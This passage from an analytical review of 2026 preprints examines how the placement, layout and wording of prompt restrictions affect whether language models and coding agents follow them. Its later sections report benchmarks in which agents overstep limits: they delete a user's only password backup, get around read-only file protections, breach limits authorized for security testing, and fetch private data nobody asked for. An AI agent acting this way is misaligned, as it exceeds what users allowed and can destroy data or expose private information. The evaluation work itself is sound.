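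Short sentences that state the limit early seem more likely to work than positive wording alone. "Reply with the number only" is short, direct and positive, so we can't tell from these results which of those qualities would help it. Rewording a restriction positively can also change its meaning. For example, "Don't suggest next steps" permits explanations and caveats, but its natural positive counterpart, "Give only the answer", rules them out.

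## Moving the restriction and changing the layout of the prompt

Zhan and colleagues found that models obeyed a word limit less often when the number came at the end of the sentence. An evaluator can also move the whole restriction, for example from the user's message to the system prompt, or from the top of a list of rules to the bottom. The wording stays the same, so both versions permit the same replies. But most experiments on placement and layout use long lists of rules or programming tasks, which are less like "answer only this" than the tests of exact word counts were.

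### System prompt or user message

Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays while following 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules at once. The study, *Prompt Design at Scale*, is a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Five rules appeared in every prompt: a word count range, a set number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked whether the essays followed each rule. Eliav put the rules either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message, leaving the system prompt blank in the second case.

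In this table, adherence is the share of individual rules that the replies satisfied, and a perfect reply satisfied all of them.

| Model | Change in adherence when 160 rules moved to the user's message | Perfect replies, 10 rules | Perfect replies, 40 rules | Perfect replies, 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 points | 85.0% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 points | 72.5% | 10.0% | 0% |
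| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear effect | 93.8% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 points | 58.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 points | 91.9% | 31.2% | 1.9% |

Claude Haiku's gain of 6.6 points equals about 11 more of the 160 rules followed per essay, while Gemini followed about 14 fewer. No reply followed all 160 rules in either position.

Eliav treats even Qwen 27B's 1.8-point loss as a real difference, but it could easily be chance. Each model wrote only 80 replies with 160 rules in each position, far too few to detect so small an effect, so the confidence intervals must treat the 12,800 rule checks as independent. They aren't, because a reply that breaks off early can miss dozens of required words at once. Gemini's loss is harder to dismiss, because curves fitted across all six list lengths show its steep decline starting at about 82 rules in the system prompt and about 46 in the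 user's message.

A prompt with 160 rules is very different from one with a single restraint instruction. Of the 160 rules, 155 concern particular words, so the placement effect mostly measures how many required words a model includes in an essay and how many banned ones it leaves out. The required first word and closing sentence are closer to restraint, because they rule out "Sure!" at the start and an offer of help at the end. But these are only two of the 160 rules, and Eliav gives no separate results for them by position. Eliav also reports the size of the placement effect only for 160 rules, which compete with one another for the model's attention, whereas a single instruction has no other rules to compete with.

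The rules also came before the essay request in both arrangements, so the experiment changed which message contained them but didn't test whether a restriction works better before the question or after it, as in "How many days are in a leap year? Reply with the number only."

### Lists, sentences and tables

Eliav also laid out the same rules in four ways: as a list in Markdown (a simple notation for headings, bullets and bold type), as the same lines without the markup, as running prose and as a table. The results don't support the common assumption among prompt writers that Markdown helps. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet 5 followed slightly more rules with Markdown than with plain lines at five of the six list lengths, but never by more than 2.1 points. Qwen 35B did better with plain lines at five of the six lengths, including by 4.8 points with 160 rules. Gemini and Qwen 27B did better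 with Markdown at some lengths and with plain lines at others.

Gemini showed the largest layout effect. With 40 rules, its adherence was 18.1 points lower for prose than for plain lines. With 80 rules, it was 10.7 points lower for prose and 15.0 lower for a table. The other four models stayed within about 2.5 points of their plain-line results in both layouts. When Eliav read Gemini's failed replies, many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the rules. Under an instruction to give only the answer, this leaked reasoning would count as an extra. A change of layout could therefore make a model add extra text by disrupting how it separates its reasoning from its reply, even if it interprets the limit equally well in both layouts.

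A second experiment used the same four layouts for an invented reference book and asked the models for facts from it. Claude Haiku answered 38.3% of the questions correctly from the longest plain-text version it received, compared with 82% to 87% from the other layouts. Claude Sonnet 5, given an even longer version, did best with plain text. These scores measure whether a model can find a fact in a long document, so they are weak evidence about whether it obeys a limit, but again no single layout was best for every model.

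### Order within a list

The January 2026 preprint *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues) tested whether models follow the first constraints in a list more reliably than the last. It covered seven models and 4,000 prompts. Each prompt asked for a piece of business writing, such as a marketing email for wireless earbuds, with between 1 and 20 constraints in the system prompt. The constraints included short paragraphs, a given tone and a ban on certain keywords. Programs checked the simpler constraints and GPT-4o-mini judged the rest.

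The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more often, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed late ones more often. Claude's and Gemini's compliance also rose sharply at position 19 and dropped abruptly at position 20. Purpura and colleagues graph these patterns but report no significance test. They suggest that architectural differences might be responsible, but note that they can't verify this for models whose designs are secret.

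Their measure makes the preference for early constraints look stronger than it may be. For each position *p* in the list they calculated

$$\text{PosCC}_p = \frac{\text{replies that followed the constraint at position } p}{\text{replies to prompts with at least } p \text{ constraints}}$$

Position 1 therefore averages over lists of every length, while position 20 includes only the longest lists. Suppose order has no effect, and a model follows 95% of constraints in lists of up to 10 and 85% in longer lists. With equal numbers of lists of each length, position 1 would score 90% and position 20 would score 85%. This would look like a preference for early constraints, although the only cause is that long lists are harder. Nearly all the models complied less when a prompt had more than 15 constraints, so this could explain some of the apparent preference in Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

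The same problem can't explain why Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on late constraints, since it pushes the scores the other way. But each model's score at position 20 comes from only about 200 replies, and the constraints differ greatly in difficulty. DeepSeek, for example, used dashed lists in only 7% of the replies that required them, but met several other constraints almost every time. A few more hard constraints at one position could produce a visible dip.

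In the August 2026 preprint *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva found that the order of constraints had almost no effect on whether models followed them. Vasileva tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints in shuffled order and checked all the replies with programs. When each list length was analyzed separately, a constraint's position explained on average less than 0.1% of the variance in whether the reply passed it. The correlation was positive at some list lengths, meaning that replies passed later constraints more often, and negative at others.

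"Less than 0.1% of the variance" sounds like nothing, but pass-or-fail results contain so much variation that a useful difference can hide in a small percentage. If the trend across positions is a straight line, then for *k* constraints with an average pass rate *p* and a correlation *ρ*,

$$\text{last} - \text{first} = \rho\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{\frac{12(k-1)}{k+1}}$$

At five constraints, where about half the checks passed, a correlation of 0.029 (the average size Vasileva found) gives a difference of about 4 percentage points. The next table applies the formula to the four correlations the paper reports, using its fitted pass rates.

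| Constraints in the prompt | Correlation with position | Implied difference, last minus first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.046 | about +5 points |
| 5 | −0.073 | about −10 points |
| 10 | −0.056 | about −8 points |
| 11 | +0.043 | about +6 points |

Hard constraints probably happened to fall late more often at some list lengths, since models are unlikely to prefer early constraints in lists of ten and late ones in lists of eleven. All 15 models received the same prompts, so an unlucky shuffle would affect all of them, and testing more models wouldn't average it out.

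### Why the two studies of order disagree

Vasileva's analysis keeps list length fixed, which removes the main flaw in Purpura and colleagues' measure. But it reports one correlation for all the models together, which could be close to zero even if order affected most of them considerably, because opposite effects could cancel out. If the patterns that Purpura and colleagues describe hold within each model family, five of Vasileva's models should follow early constraints better (three Llamas, a Qwen and a DeepSeek) and five should follow late ones better (three Claudes and two Geminis). The remaining five come from families that the earlier study didn't test.

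The studies tested different models, and Vasileva's are mostly newer, so the preferences may also have faded. The number of constraints explains less of the disagreement. Vasileva tested at most 12, so it could still explain the rise and fall at positions 19 and 20, but both studies cover shorter lists.

The difference in design is probably the main reason, since one analysis mixes position with list length and the other mixes models with opposite tendencies. Vasileva has released all the models' outputs, so anyone could recalculate the correlations for each model at each list length.

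In Vasileva's tests, the models had to put their answers between special tags, and the scoring programs normally checked only the text inside them. A preamble before the tags or an offer of help after them did not affect the score. The order of constraints could therefore have changed how often models added such text without changing any of the published results.

### Configuration files for coding agents

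A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read and edit the files of a software project. Many projects include a configuration file with standing instructions for the agent, and people give conflicting advice about how long it should be and where the important rules should go. In a May 2026 preprint, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan tested some of this advice in 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

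The configuration file contained an instruction to begin every function (a self-contained block of code) that the agent wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". The outcome was the share of functions that began with this comment. The agent never wrote it without the instruction, so every instance was a response to the file. The table below gives the main results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 50 sessions for each arrangement except in the last row, which pools two arrangements on each side.

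| What varied | Arrangements | Share of functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Line of the instruction in a 250-line file | 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of configuration files | one, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction in another file | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

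None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The data favour the conclusion of no effect by about 10 to 1 for file length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For position and the number of files, McMillan found no significant effect but could not rule one out.

McMillan's claim that the results rule out position effects larger than about 6 points seems too strong. The observed drop from the top of the file to the bottom was 5.9 points, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points, so the true drop could be roughly 0 to 12 points. Putting an important rule at the top of the file may help a little, but the study wasn't precise enough to establish this.

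The main file asked the agent to add a marker to functions, but a separate file said that comments should never appear "inside the function body itself". The agent couldn't obey both, and it inserted the marker in about 64% of functions whether or not the second file prohibited it. In this test, the restriction therefore had no measurable effect. This may be because the request was more specific, came with a reason (an internal audit system needed the marker) or was in the main file. McMillan did not vary these factors.

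Results for the other models were similar. For Claude Opus 4.6, McMillan compared a simple arrangement with one that combined a mid-file instruction, a second file and a contradiction. The share of marked functions was 54.9% with the simple arrangement and 57.7% with the combined one, a difference well within chance. For Opus 4.7, which ran on a different version of Claude Code, the shares were 82.0% and 81.2%.

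The task and the function's position in the session mattered much more than the structure of the file. When the task was to build an analytics page, 71.3% of functions had the marker, compared with 45.1% when the task was to rework an existing sidebar. Within a session, the odds that a function contained the marker fell by about 5.6% on average with each additional function, though the decline was uneven and differed by task. McMillan noticed the decline only during the analysis, so it needs an independent test. If it holds for restrictions too, an agent told to "touch no other file" might obey at first and drift later, and a test with short tasks would miss the problem.

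### Short codes instead of sentences

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) compared three ways of writing the same programming rules. The longest version used full sentences such as "Do not use Tailwind CSS" (Tailwind is a tool for styling web pages), and its blocks of rules averaged 428 characters. The middle version shortened the sentences to phrases, averaging 154 characters per block, and the shortest reduced them to codes such as "[!Y]NO_TW", averaging 122. In the main experiment, reported in April 2026, seven combinations of models worked through 12 tasks in three stages (design, coding and review), and a program checked whether the code obeyed each of six rules.

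| Version | Runs | Average share of rules obeyed | Share obeyed among rules that oppose the model's usual approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | 82 | 97.2% | 91.5% |
| Short phrases | 81 | 96.3% | 89.5% |
| Full sentences | 84 | 97.0% | 90.5% |

The differences are negligible. The 95% interval for the difference between the codes and the full sentences runs from −2.6 to +2.1 points. Tang doesn't claim to have proved the versions equivalent, but large effects look unlikely for tasks like these.

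High compliance could be part of the reason, since models obeyed ordinary rules at least 99% of the time in every version, which left almost no room for wording or layout to help. At the other extreme, models nearly always broke some rules. When a task required one method of styling a web page and prohibited the model's usual one, models broke the rule in 19 of 21 runs. In a smaller follow-up with one model, all nine runs, three with each version, broke a ban on a common Python library for handling web addresses. Farajidizaji and Raina's opening lines also mattered little at either extreme. Tang's averages combine rules near 100% with a few near zero, so they are a weak test of whether layout matters for rules that models obey only some of the time.

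Replacing a sentence with a code also changes several things at once, including wording, length and punctuation, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. The rules specify which tools the code in the reply may use, so they limit the method more than they limit extra content. A reply could obey all six rules and still include three paragraphs of unrequested explanation.

Tang also tried removing the rules from the coding stage, so that the second model saw only the design document the first had written. Claude Opus obeyed 94.4% of the rules either way. DeepSeek obeyed 98.5% when it received the rules again and 95.8% when it did not, but each figure covers only about a dozen runs. The design document presumably included most of the rules.

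The checking program needed substantial repairs. It first reported 73 broken rules, but 26 of these were the program's own errors, such as counting a banned word in a comment as use of the banned tool. Errors on that scale could easily hide a layout effect of 1 or 2 points.

### Format, persona and urgency together

Real prompts often combine a required format with a role for the model and some language about how important the task is. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, varied all three in a September 2026 preprint:

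- The format was unrestricted, JSON or XML (another standard data format).
- The persona was absent, a generic developer or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience.
- The urgency was absent, moderate (a request for care and accuracy) or extreme (a production outage, with the user's job at stake).

Five OpenAI models attempted 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations, for 22,140 attempts in total. The outcome was the share of problems for which the code passed every test. For each combination of a format, a persona and an urgency message, Jadhav and colleagues then calculated the interaction

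$$I = Y_{\text{all three}} - (Y_{\text{none}} + \Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{persona}} + \Delta_{\text{urgency}})$$

where *Y* is the share of problems solved and each Δ is the change caused by adding that element alone. A negative *I* means that the combination did worse than the separate effects would predict.

In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the combinations lowered scores by 3 to 12 points more than predicted. The largest interaction was −12.2 points, or about 20 problems, for GPT-4o mini with JSON, the senior persona and moderate urgency. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were resistant to this effect. In o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, requiring a format improved the results. The direction of the effect therefore depended more on model family than on model size.

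The formula leaves some doubt about how consistent the effect in the GPT-4o models really is. Each Δ is measured from the same plain prompt, so the equation simplifies to

$$I = Y_{\text{all three}} + 2Y_{\text{none}} - Y_{\text{format}} - Y_{\text{persona}} - Y_{\text{urgency}}$$

If a model scores 2 points too low on the plain prompt by chance, all eight of its interactions become 4 points more negative. Each element would also look harmless or helpful on its own, which is part of what Jadhav and colleagues report. Such an error probably can't explain an interaction of −12 points, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

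This experiment measures ability under a format restriction, not compliance with it. If a model ignored the request for JSON and wrote ordinary code, the scoring program extracted the code anyway and ran it. But the program recorded how it extracted each answer, so those records could show whether a persona or an urgent message changed how often models followed the format.

The urgency messages are the closest these studies come to testing emphasis, but they emphasised the importance of the programming task, not the limit on the reply. Someone trying to keep a model from adding extra text is more likely to write "ONLY the number" in capitals, put the restriction in bold or repeat it at the end.

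### Shorter prompts

In the December 2025 preprint *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, Baxi asked nine models to explain ideas such as recursion or photosynthesis in exactly 35 words, using prompts of about 2, 13, 27, 69 and 135 words. Three language models scored each reply from 0 to 10 on how close it came to 35 words, although a program could have counted the words exactly. The average score was 8.12 with the shortest prompts, 6.54 with the 27-word prompts and 8.03 with the longest. Baxi reports this U-shaped pattern in 70 of 72 combinations of model and topic, and concludes that medium-length prompts are the worst for obeying limits.

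The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt length, because the shorter prompts also contained less information. GPT-5.1 had been told to keep the word limit but "reduce context and examples" when shortening them. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would need a long and a short prompt with the same content, as Tang had for the programming rules. It's also unclear where the limit appeared in the shortest condition, since a two-word prompt has no room for "exactly 35 words". It may have been in the system prompt, where a later experiment in the paper put it.

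In that later experiment, Baxi deleted phrases encouraging "comprehensive", "detailed" and "helpful" replies from the system prompt of the 27-word prompts, but kept the word limit. The nine models' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.08–0.29 to 0.95–1.00, and 71 of the 72 combinations improved. Baxi describes this as removing the effect of training for helpfulness, but the experiment changed only the prompt. A simpler reading is that the original prompts contained conflicting instructions, and the models usually followed the ones encouraging detail.

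This could help with restraint, since many companies' system prompts ask for helpful and thorough replies while the user's message asks for a bare answer. However, the reported size of the improvement is unreliable until someone resolves two discrepancies or repeats the experiment. The starting scores in this experiment average 0.18, while the main results give 6.54 out of 10 for what should be the same condition. The nine models listed in the methods also differ from the nine in the results.

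### Effects that hold across models, and missing tests

In these studies, no change of placement or layout helped every model. Moving rules to the user's message helped some models and hurt others, and so did adding Markdown. Requiring a particular format while adding a persona and urgency hurt the GPT-4o models, but a required format helped o3-mini. List order either had opposite effects on different models or had almost no effect. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the best position or layout for one model will suit another.

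Two changes to what the prompt demands each had a consistent effect across every model tested. Deleting requests for detail improved results in Baxi's tests, and adding more rules worsened them in all five of Eliav's models and all 15 of Vasileva's. In Vasileva's data, the average pass rate for a single constraint fell from 71% when it stood alone to 29% when it was one of twelve. Forbidden-word rules held up better than most, keeping 89% of their original pass rate in prompts with eight or more constraints, while rules that required a model to count or keep track of something tended to deteriorate faster. "No extras" might resemble either kind, since it's a prohibition but applies to the whole reply.

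None of these seven studies compared the effect of placing the same restrictive instruction, such as "Reply with the number only", before the question, after the question and in the system prompt. None tested the effect of putting such an instruction in capitals, in bold type or on a separate line, of repeating it, or of placing a long document between it and the reply. A good test would count preambles, explanations and offers of help separately, because an instruction placed just before the reply might prevent some of these but not others.

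Eliav has published the raw outputs, including 80 essays per model for each position with only ten rules. Without collecting new replies, anyone could use them to check whether the required first word and closing sentence appeared more often when the rules were in the system prompt or in the user's message.

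## Stating a limit compared with rewording it

Experiments on placement and layout keep the limit in the prompt and change where it goes or how it looks. Other experiments compare prompts that state a limit with prompts that leave it out. A prompt without the limit isn't a paraphrase of the prompt with it, so these experiments don't test wording, though they are easy to confuse with ones that do because both kinds compare two versions of a prompt. For example, deleting "Reply with the number only" from the leap-year prompt removes information about what the user wants, and "A leap year has 366 days" becomes a good reply.

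Let *S* be the set of outputs that the limit permits, and let *P*₀(*S*) be the share of outputs in that set when the prompt doesn't mention the limit. For two equivalent wordings *w* and *v*,

$$P_w(S) - P_v(S) = \big[P_w(S) - P_0(S)\big] - \big[P_v(S) - P_0(S)\big]$$

The effect of stating a limit is the difference between a model's results with the limit and without it. The effect of rewording is the difference between its results under two wordings of the same limit, so an experiment that tests only one wording against no limit can't measure it. For example, if a model gives a bare number 40% of the time unprompted and 95% of the time when told "Reply with the number only", that wording raises the rate by 55 percentage points. An equivalent wording might also reach 95%, or only 60%.

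Most of the evidence on scope statements for agents comes from experiments that add or remove a limit. The six studies below are preprints from 2026.

### Limits on text answers

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave models three-part questions with reference material that usually covered only one or two of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether a foreign degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is high enough, when the material doesn't cover averages. There were 30 cases, and each model answered each one five times.

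In one condition, the system prompt only introduced the reference material. In the other, it added "Answer only from the reference material above" and asked the model to point out any part the material didn't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the replies, and the percentages leave out parts a model refused to discuss.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, no limit | Claude Haiku 4.5, limit stated | Llama 3.1 8B, no limit | Llama 3.1 8B, limit stated |
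|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a claim about an uncovered part | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Answered a covered part but added an unsupported claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Left a covered part unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The effect on uncovered parts is large, and it was still large when a different judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored the same replies. By its scores, the rates fell from 85% to 2% and from 93% to 9%.

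The claims added to covered parts are closer to extras, since the model answers and then adds more than the material supports. The size of this remaining problem is uncertain. When the limit was stated, the Sonnet judge flagged added claims in 17% of Haiku's covered parts and 19% of Llama's, far more than the first judge had. Many of these answers overstated the material, such as by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into "No". Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the verdicts and agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 and the Sonnet judge on 22.

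Nobody had told the models to stay within the material, so the 71% and 90% aren't rates of disobedience. Mohammadi likewise describes them as what a model does when it has no instructions about how to use the material. The experiment also tested only one wording, which combined a limit with an instruction to admit the gap instead, so we don't know how well the limit would have worked alone.

Mohammadi reports that in earlier runs at temperature zero, one case produced the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day, then the opposite answer in all three runs six days later. An evaluator who tests two wordings on different days could mistake this drift for an effect of wording. Mohammadi ran both conditions on the same day.

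Limits on length have less consistent effects. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models for complete answers within about 200 words. Across 330 questions, this instruction alone cut the number of tokens by 45.3%. The cut was 68.4% for Qwen2.5-3B but 17.5% for Mistral-7B. A model that already writes about 200 words has little to cut, so these percentages don't show which model followed the instruction better. The share of replies under 200 words would measure compliance better, but the main results include only the tokens saved.

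Stating a length limit can make a reply longer. Alyosify and colleagues compared ordinary replies from Mistral-7B with replies from their full system, which combines an instruction setting a 200-word limit with a mechanism that ends long replies early. Among their examples from eight subjects, the mathematics reply grew from 183 tokens to 260. The mechanism can only shorten a reply, so the instruction must have caused the growth. The model probably treated 200 words as a target, which is a risk with any numerical limit well above what the answer needs.

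### Removing an agent's scope statement

An agent can exceed a request in what it does as well as in what it writes. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied harmless requests that could lead a coding agent to do more than it was asked. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes the only backup of some passwords along with the rubbish.

They wrote 76 scenarios, each with two prompts that differed only in that one contained a scope statement under the label "Scope of consent". A checker then searched the agent's commands and file changes for any action on a fixed list of out-of-scope actions. The table gives the share of scenarios in which Claude Code took at least one such action, with 95% intervals in brackets.

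| Model running in Claude Code | With the scope statement | Without it | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% (0.0–4.8) | 17.1% (10.3–27.1) | 17.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% (1.4–11.0) | 21.1% (13.4–31.5) | 17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% (1.4–11.0) | 15.8% (9.3–25.6) | 11.9 |

All three differences are statistically significant, even under the least favourable assumption, that no scenario went wrong under both prompts.

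The checker applied the same list of forbidden actions to both prompts, though, and a user who never mentioned a limit might accept some of them. Two people reviewed 50 runs from a larger benchmark in the same study. The checker had flagged 25 of these runs, but one reviewer considered only 15 of them overeager and the other 19. So some of the rise in the table may come from actions that a reasonable person would have allowed.

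The larger benchmark has 500 scenarios, which differ in how explicitly they state the scope, as well as in prompt style, file arrangement, the number of distractions and which forbidden actions the checker looks for. In this benchmark, stating the scope more explicitly made little difference.

| Scope in the prompt or files | GLM-4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Hinted at in a file | 12.2% | 12.2% |
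| Stated explicitly | 11.8% | 10.1% |

The drop from the top row to the bottom row is 2.6 points for GLM-4.6 and 3.1 for MiniMax-M2.7, and neither trend is significant. With about 167 scenarios per row, the 95% interval for GLM-4.6's drop is roughly −5 to +10 points, so a true effect as large as 17 points looks unlikely in this set.

Qu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to dilution by the other four features. But varying those features evenly averages the effect across them, which doesn't by itself make it smaller. Without a scope statement, GLM-4.6 overstepped about as often in the larger set as in the 76 pairs (14.4% and 17.1%). With one, it overstepped in 11.8% of scenarios in the larger set and in none of the 76 pairs. The explicit statements in the larger set evidently prevented far less overstepping, perhaps because they covered the forbidden actions less clearly. Qu and colleagues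 also note that they curated the 76 pairs by hand and that these pairs may be especially sensitive to the scope statement.

The small set also gave unstable results. With a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices), MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the scope statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. Its rate with the statement was 3.9%, so the lower figure would leave a difference of less than 3 points. The larger set gave steadier results, with GLM-4.6 scoring between 11.4% and 12.8% across three seeds.

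The choice of agent software mattered more than the scope statement. In the larger benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Each product kept its own default system prompt, so some of this difference may come from the instructions in those prompts.

A more specific prohibition had a clearer effect in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026). The study took the opening turns of 100 real coding sessions and had a language model simulate the user and the computer from there. In one test, the agent needed to change a file that the computer had marked as read-only. Without a written rule, each of the three models tested got around this protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. With a project rule against editing read-only files or changing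 their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around it, and Kimi K3 did so in 13 sessions.

Lim and Neo point out that without the rule, an agent could reasonably think the file's permissions were wrong and needed fixing. The rule removed this ambiguity, so most of the drop probably comes from the information it added. They tried only one wording, so it's unclear whether another would also have stopped Kimi K3.

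A separate judge scored how far each agent overstepped in general, on a scale from 1 to 10. Kimi K3's average rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.89, although it got around the protection far less often. The judge may have scored getting around the protection more harshly once it broke a written rule.

### Whether agents infer limits or match the text

Qu and colleagues also argue from their 76 pairs that when a prompt spells out the scope, the agent stops working out the limits for itself and starts "pattern-matching declaration text". If they're right, a benchmark whose prompts state the scope measures a kind of text matching, and its scores may be weak evidence of how an agent behaves for users who don't list what is off-limits.

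Testing agents without stated limits as well is sensible whatever the mechanism is, because users often leave limits unstated and some failures only appear when they do. But the paired results can't show that agents match text, because an agent that understood and followed the scope statement would produce the same figures. A careful human assistant would also delete fewer of the wrong files after reading a list of what to leave alone.

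If agents mechanically matched scope statements, an explicit one should have brought the rate close to zero on the larger benchmark too, but it didn't. This is evidence against a simple version of the idea, though agents could also be matching text badly.

Two experiments could distinguish between the explanations. In one, the evaluator would reword the scope statement to permit the same actions but share few words with the original or with the file names. An agent that relies on matching words should do worse with the reworded version. In the other, the evaluator would leave one forbidden action off an otherwise complete list. If a scope statement makes an agent stop inferring limits, the agent should take the unlisted action more often than it does with no scope statement. Qu and colleagues ran neither experiment.

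### A benchmark with both comparisons

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests a limit and a reworded version of it on the same tasks. It contains 30 simulated security tests of websites, in which a client has authorized an agent to look for weaknesses. The agent can finish a task only by doing something the limit forbids, so the right response is to stop without finishing.

Each task has three versions of its prompt. One includes a statement that no restrictions apply, one gives the limit in a short casual message, and one gives it in a formal document with headings and a list of rules. Eight models each attempted every version three times. A checker recorded whether the agent finished. When it hadn't, a language-model judge read the whole run to see whether the agent had broken the limit.

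| Model | Finished, no restrictions | Finished, limit stated | Broke the limit | Breaches, casual minus formal (points) | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% | +11.1 | −2 to +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 65.6% | −2.2 | −16 to +12 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 67.8% | 23.3% | 57.2% | −7.8 | −22 to +7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 18.9% | 45.0% | +1.1 | −13 to +16 |
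| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 13.3% | 35.0% | +3.3 | −11 to +17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 39.4% | −1.1 | −15 to +13 |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 13.3% | −6.7 | −17 to +3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 24.4% | −1.1 | −14 to +11 |

The paper gives no intervals for the individual models' differences. The intervals in the last column are approximations, calculated from the published rates as if all 90 runs of a model under each wording were independent.

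Stating the limit lowered the share of tasks finished from about 50% to 16% on average. Switching between the casual and formal versions changed it by 0.4 points overall (95% interval −2.6 to +1.8), and by no more than 6.7 points for any one model. In this benchmark, whether the prompt contained the limit therefore mattered far more than which of the two versions it used. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of stating a limit, because the prompts without it explicitly allowed any means. Models given neither the limit nor that permission might have finished fewer tasks than models given the permission.

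For breaches of any kind, the pooled difference was also −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.0 to +4.2. Caldwell and colleagues attribute this to "cancellation", meaning that the casual wording led some models to break the limit more often and others less often. The differences in the table go both ways, but with 90 runs per wording, chance alone would typically produce differences of about 7 points even if wording affected no model. The eight observed differences are typically 5.6 points (root mean square). The data therefore neither show nor rule out that opposite effects cancelled out. Caldwell and colleagues say that 30 tasks are too few to settle the matter for individual models.

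The largest difference, for Claude Opus 4.8, may reflect the wording's effect on the judge as well as on the agent, since both saw the same version of the limit. Almost all of the difference comes from the judge's verdicts, as the share of tasks finished differed by only 1.1 points. The judge also tended to flag too many runs. In a blinded check of 50 runs it had marked as breaches, an expert rejected 14 of the verdicts.

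The two versions also differ in more than formality, since the formal document adds some listed rules and the casual message sometimes narrows the goal itself. Changing the tone from casual to formal is also only one kind of rewording, and the 21-point gap in Zhan and colleagues' word-count tests involved no change of tone. The pooled result is decent evidence that formality has no large and consistent effect on tasks like these, but it can't support a general claim that the wording of scope statements doesn't matter.

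### Several instructions to do only what was asked

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents fetch only the information a request needs, which is the closest equivalent for agents to "answer only this". The benchmark has 720 requests in eight areas, such as banking and healthcare. In each area, the agent has six tools that fetch private information, such as an account balance or a list of prescriptions. Annotators identified the smallest set of tools that would be enough for each request. If a user says "check my balance", an agent that also fetches recent transactions has exceeded that set.

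Seven models handled every request three times. With no limit in the prompt, they called an average of 1.72 tools for every one they needed. Zhang and colleagues then tried five different instructions:

| Instruction | Tools called per required tool | Share of required tools called | Unneeded calls per required tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the tools on this list | 0.96 | 95% | 0.01 |
| Perform only actions the user explicitly requested | 1.42 | 89% | 0.53 |
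| Access only the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% | 0.32 |
| State what the user is asking for, then do only that | 1.74 | 96% | 0.78 |
| If the request is ambiguous, ask one question first | 1.09 | 74% | 0.35 |

The last column is the first minus the second, since every tool called is either required or unneeded. The instruction to ask a question has the lowest ratio apart from the list, but it led to about as many unneeded calls as the minimum-data instruction did. Its ratio is lower because the agents also called fewer of the tools they needed. This is partly an artefact of the benchmark, which doesn't answer the agent's question and scores the request as if the agent had done nothing.

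The list worked almost perfectly because it contained exactly the required tools. This is an extreme case of adding information, since the list effectively gave the agent the answer. When Zhang and colleagues padded the list with unnecessary tools, unneeded calls rose roughly in proportion to the padding. This fits the idea that agents treat a stated scope as permission to use everything in it and stop judging what they need. But agents also call unneeded tools without any list, so a looser list may let them do what they would have done anyway. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing how often agents call the same unneeded tool when a list permits it and when there is no list.

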